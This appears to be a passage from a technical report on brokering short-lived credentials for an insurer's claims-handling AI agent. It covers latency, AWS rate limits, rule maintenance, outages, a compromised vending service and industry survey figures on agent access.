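| *AIP* | Tokens for one handover between agents | 2.4 ms |
| Sasidharan and colleagues | PayPal's gateway, with a simulated model behind it | 4 ms |
| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | Policy check on simulated requests | 12.4 ms |
| *Securing the Agent* | Search with access checks | 19 ms |
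| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Broker for a change on Kubernetes, a system for running software | 28.2 ms |
| *Before the Tool Call* | Policy check in the cloud, without the trip there | 53 ms |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Broker for a change on AWS | 136.9 ms |

Deciding whether to allow a request is usually quick. In *Securing the Agent*, the trip to the authorization server took about 14 of the 19 milliseconds, and evaluating the policy took less than one. Running the check locally isn't always faster. In *Before the Tool Call*, a local check took 174 milliseconds because it had to start a new Python process.

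Handlers would hardly notice any of these delays on a single question. In *Securing the Agent*, a commercial model took three to seven seconds to respond, so even 137 milliseconds would add only 2–5%. But if the agent opened 250 files one after another and each record token added that delay, the total would be 34 seconds, which is another reason to issue one user-level token for a question about all the handler's claims.

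Issuers also limit how quickly they supply tokens. By default, AWS allows each account 600 requests a second in each region, shared between AssumeRole and several other operations. The insurer's busy rate of 24,000 tokens an hour is about seven a second, or about 1% of that limit. A nightly job that needed a separate token for each of the 50,000 claims would take at least 83 seconds to get them, and could use up the limit it shares with every other program in the account.

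AWS advises customers who reach the limit to use regional addresses, each with its own quota, and to request longer-lasting credentials. The insurer should try the regional addresses first, because longer-lasting credentials reduce the protection it built the service to provide.

### Maintaining rules and explaining refusals

A broker can take more work to build and run than a small demonstration suggests. Dantuluri and Sundi's demonstration has about 160 lines of code. PayPal's gateway and its supporting services have about 52,000, plus at least 35,000 lines of tests, although they also translate between model suppliers and track spending. The insurer's vending service would be much closer in size to the demonstration, but it would still need monitoring, tests, backups and staff on call. In a January 2026 survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organisations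 needed one to ten days of engineering work to handle authentication and credentials for a typical agent.

Each new tool also needs a template, and each change to the claims table may break an old one. If several teams keep copies of the same rule, the copies can become inconsistent. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of three teams that maintain a gateway, an agent and a tool server, where a threshold is updated in two of the copies but not the third. The paper proposes writing the rule once and having a program generate all three versions.

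PayPal tests new spending rules in shadow mode, which logs what they would block without blocking it. The insurer could test a narrower template the same way while the old one stays in force. The log would show which legitimate questions the new template would block.

When the agent can't open a claim, the cause could be an expired sign-in, an unknown agent, an outdated assignment list, a faulty template or the database's rules. OpenAI recommends that staff be able to see which control refused a task and what would justify an exception. HashiCorp puts the same identifier in the logs of the web application, agent, tool server and vault, so staff can trace a question through all four. The insurer already has a request reference it could use as that identifier.

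The agent itself may need less detail. *aiAuthZ* returns a specific reason, such as `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, which helps developers but could help an attacker find out what exists. PayPal gives the same "not found or not available" reply for models that don't exist and models the user isn't allowed to see, and records the real reason in its log. The insurer should do the same for claim numbers.

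*AGENTCAP* lowers an agent's trust score after every refusal, which makes repeated probing visible. If handlers share an agent, the insurer should keep a separate score for each handler, because otherwise a few who mistype claim numbers could lock out all 200.

### When the vending service stops

If the vending service fails, an agent using one-minute tokens loses access to claims within a minute. Hartman's comparison lists minting as having no single point of failure because the agent calls the target service directly, but that is true only until the agent's current token expires.

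The draft requires the broker to stop issuing credentials if any of four parts fails: the part that makes decisions, the part that delivers credentials, the store of long-lived credentials or the audit log. If each part works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are working at once 99.6% of the time. The broker would then be unable to issue tokens for about 35 hours a year, compared with nine hours if it relied on a single part. The insurer can reduce this downtime by running copies of each part in separate data centres. PayPal reports 99.999% availability for its gateway.

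Staff will want a way around the service during an outage, and an improvised one may stay open afterwards. Hartman's emergency procedure requires two people to authorize access, logs what they do, ends access after 30 minutes by default and requires a review. At the insurer, a similar procedure could let supervisors open urgent claims in the claims application while the agent stays offline.

### When an attacker takes over the vending service

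A vending service is also the insurer's most valuable target for attackers, because it can obtain access to every claim. Sasidharan and colleagues say the same of PayPal's gateway, which handles credentials for every model supplier. Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used program that holds companies' keys for AI models. Attackers added code that stole keys and passwords from the machines running LiteLLM. According to the draft, this affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

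Hartman's main protection is to separate decisions from credentials. The part that approves requests can't read any credential, and the part that delivers credentials accepts only signed approvals. This helps, but an attacker who controls the approving part and one agent could still approve that agent's requests. Taking over the delivering part is worse, because it must briefly hold the long-lived credential in memory while it creates a token.

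The insurer can limit the damage by using session tags instead of session policies. If the service narrows each credential with a session policy, an attacker who controls the service can leave the policy out and get a credential for the whole table in one call. With session tags, the role's own policy can require a claim number, so each credential opens only one claim. The attacker would then need 50,000 credentials to open every claim, which would take 83 seconds at AWS's default limit or about two hours at the insurer's normal busy rate. An alert on unusual volume could catch the fast attack, but probably not the slow one.

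To catch a slow attack, the insurer could add a fictitious claim that belongs to no handler and raise an alarm if anyone requests it. Hartman suggests doing the same with credentials that nobody should use. A program outside the vending service could also compare the claims in the database's log with the questions recorded by the claims application, provided the service can't edit either log.

### When a plain role is the better choice

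For some agents, a vending service isn't worth running. A plain role suits an agent whose users all have the same rights, or one that works only with invented test data. It also suits a program whose task never changes, such as a nightly job that counts open claims and can read only the status field.

A small company may be safer with several narrow roles that its staff understand than with a vending service that nobody has time to maintain. The roles should still have short-lived credentials, which cloud platforms can supply without a custom service.

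If the data store can't check access to individual records, a gateway in front of it can, so that limitation alone doesn't justify using a role. The insurer could start with a role while it tests the agent on invented claims, but should replace it before the agent reads real ones.

### What organisations use now

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Agents used workload identities at 52% of organisations, shared service accounts at 43% and the identities of human users at 31% (organisations could give more than one answer). A third didn't know how often they replaced their agents' credentials.

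SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, published in August. It asked how their organisations give agents access:

| Access given to agents | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 32.7% |
| Broad access, reviewed periodically | 38.1% |
| Broad access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9% |
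| All the permissions of whoever deployed the agent | Nearly 11% |
| No consistent process | Almost 9% |

Only 34.2% checked an agent's authorization when it tried to act, yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed.

Short-lived credentials are not yet standard either. Akeyless' *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* surveyed 400 IT and security leaders in 2026. Every organisation used some long-lived credentials for its agents, and only 45% used any short-lived ones.

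Security vendors paid for or ran these surveys (Aembit the January one, Cequence the August one and Akeyless its own). The results also depend on the question. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 21% of organisations used shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions for agents, about half the January survey's figure for shared accounts. None of the published figures show how many organisations limit tokens to individual records.

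NIST says long-lived keys persist because they are often the fastest way to get a first version of an agent working. Demand for short-lived credentials is moderate. When asked in January what would most help them expand their use of agents safely, 32% of survey respondents chose short-lived access for each task, while 52% chose being able to see what agents are doing in real time.
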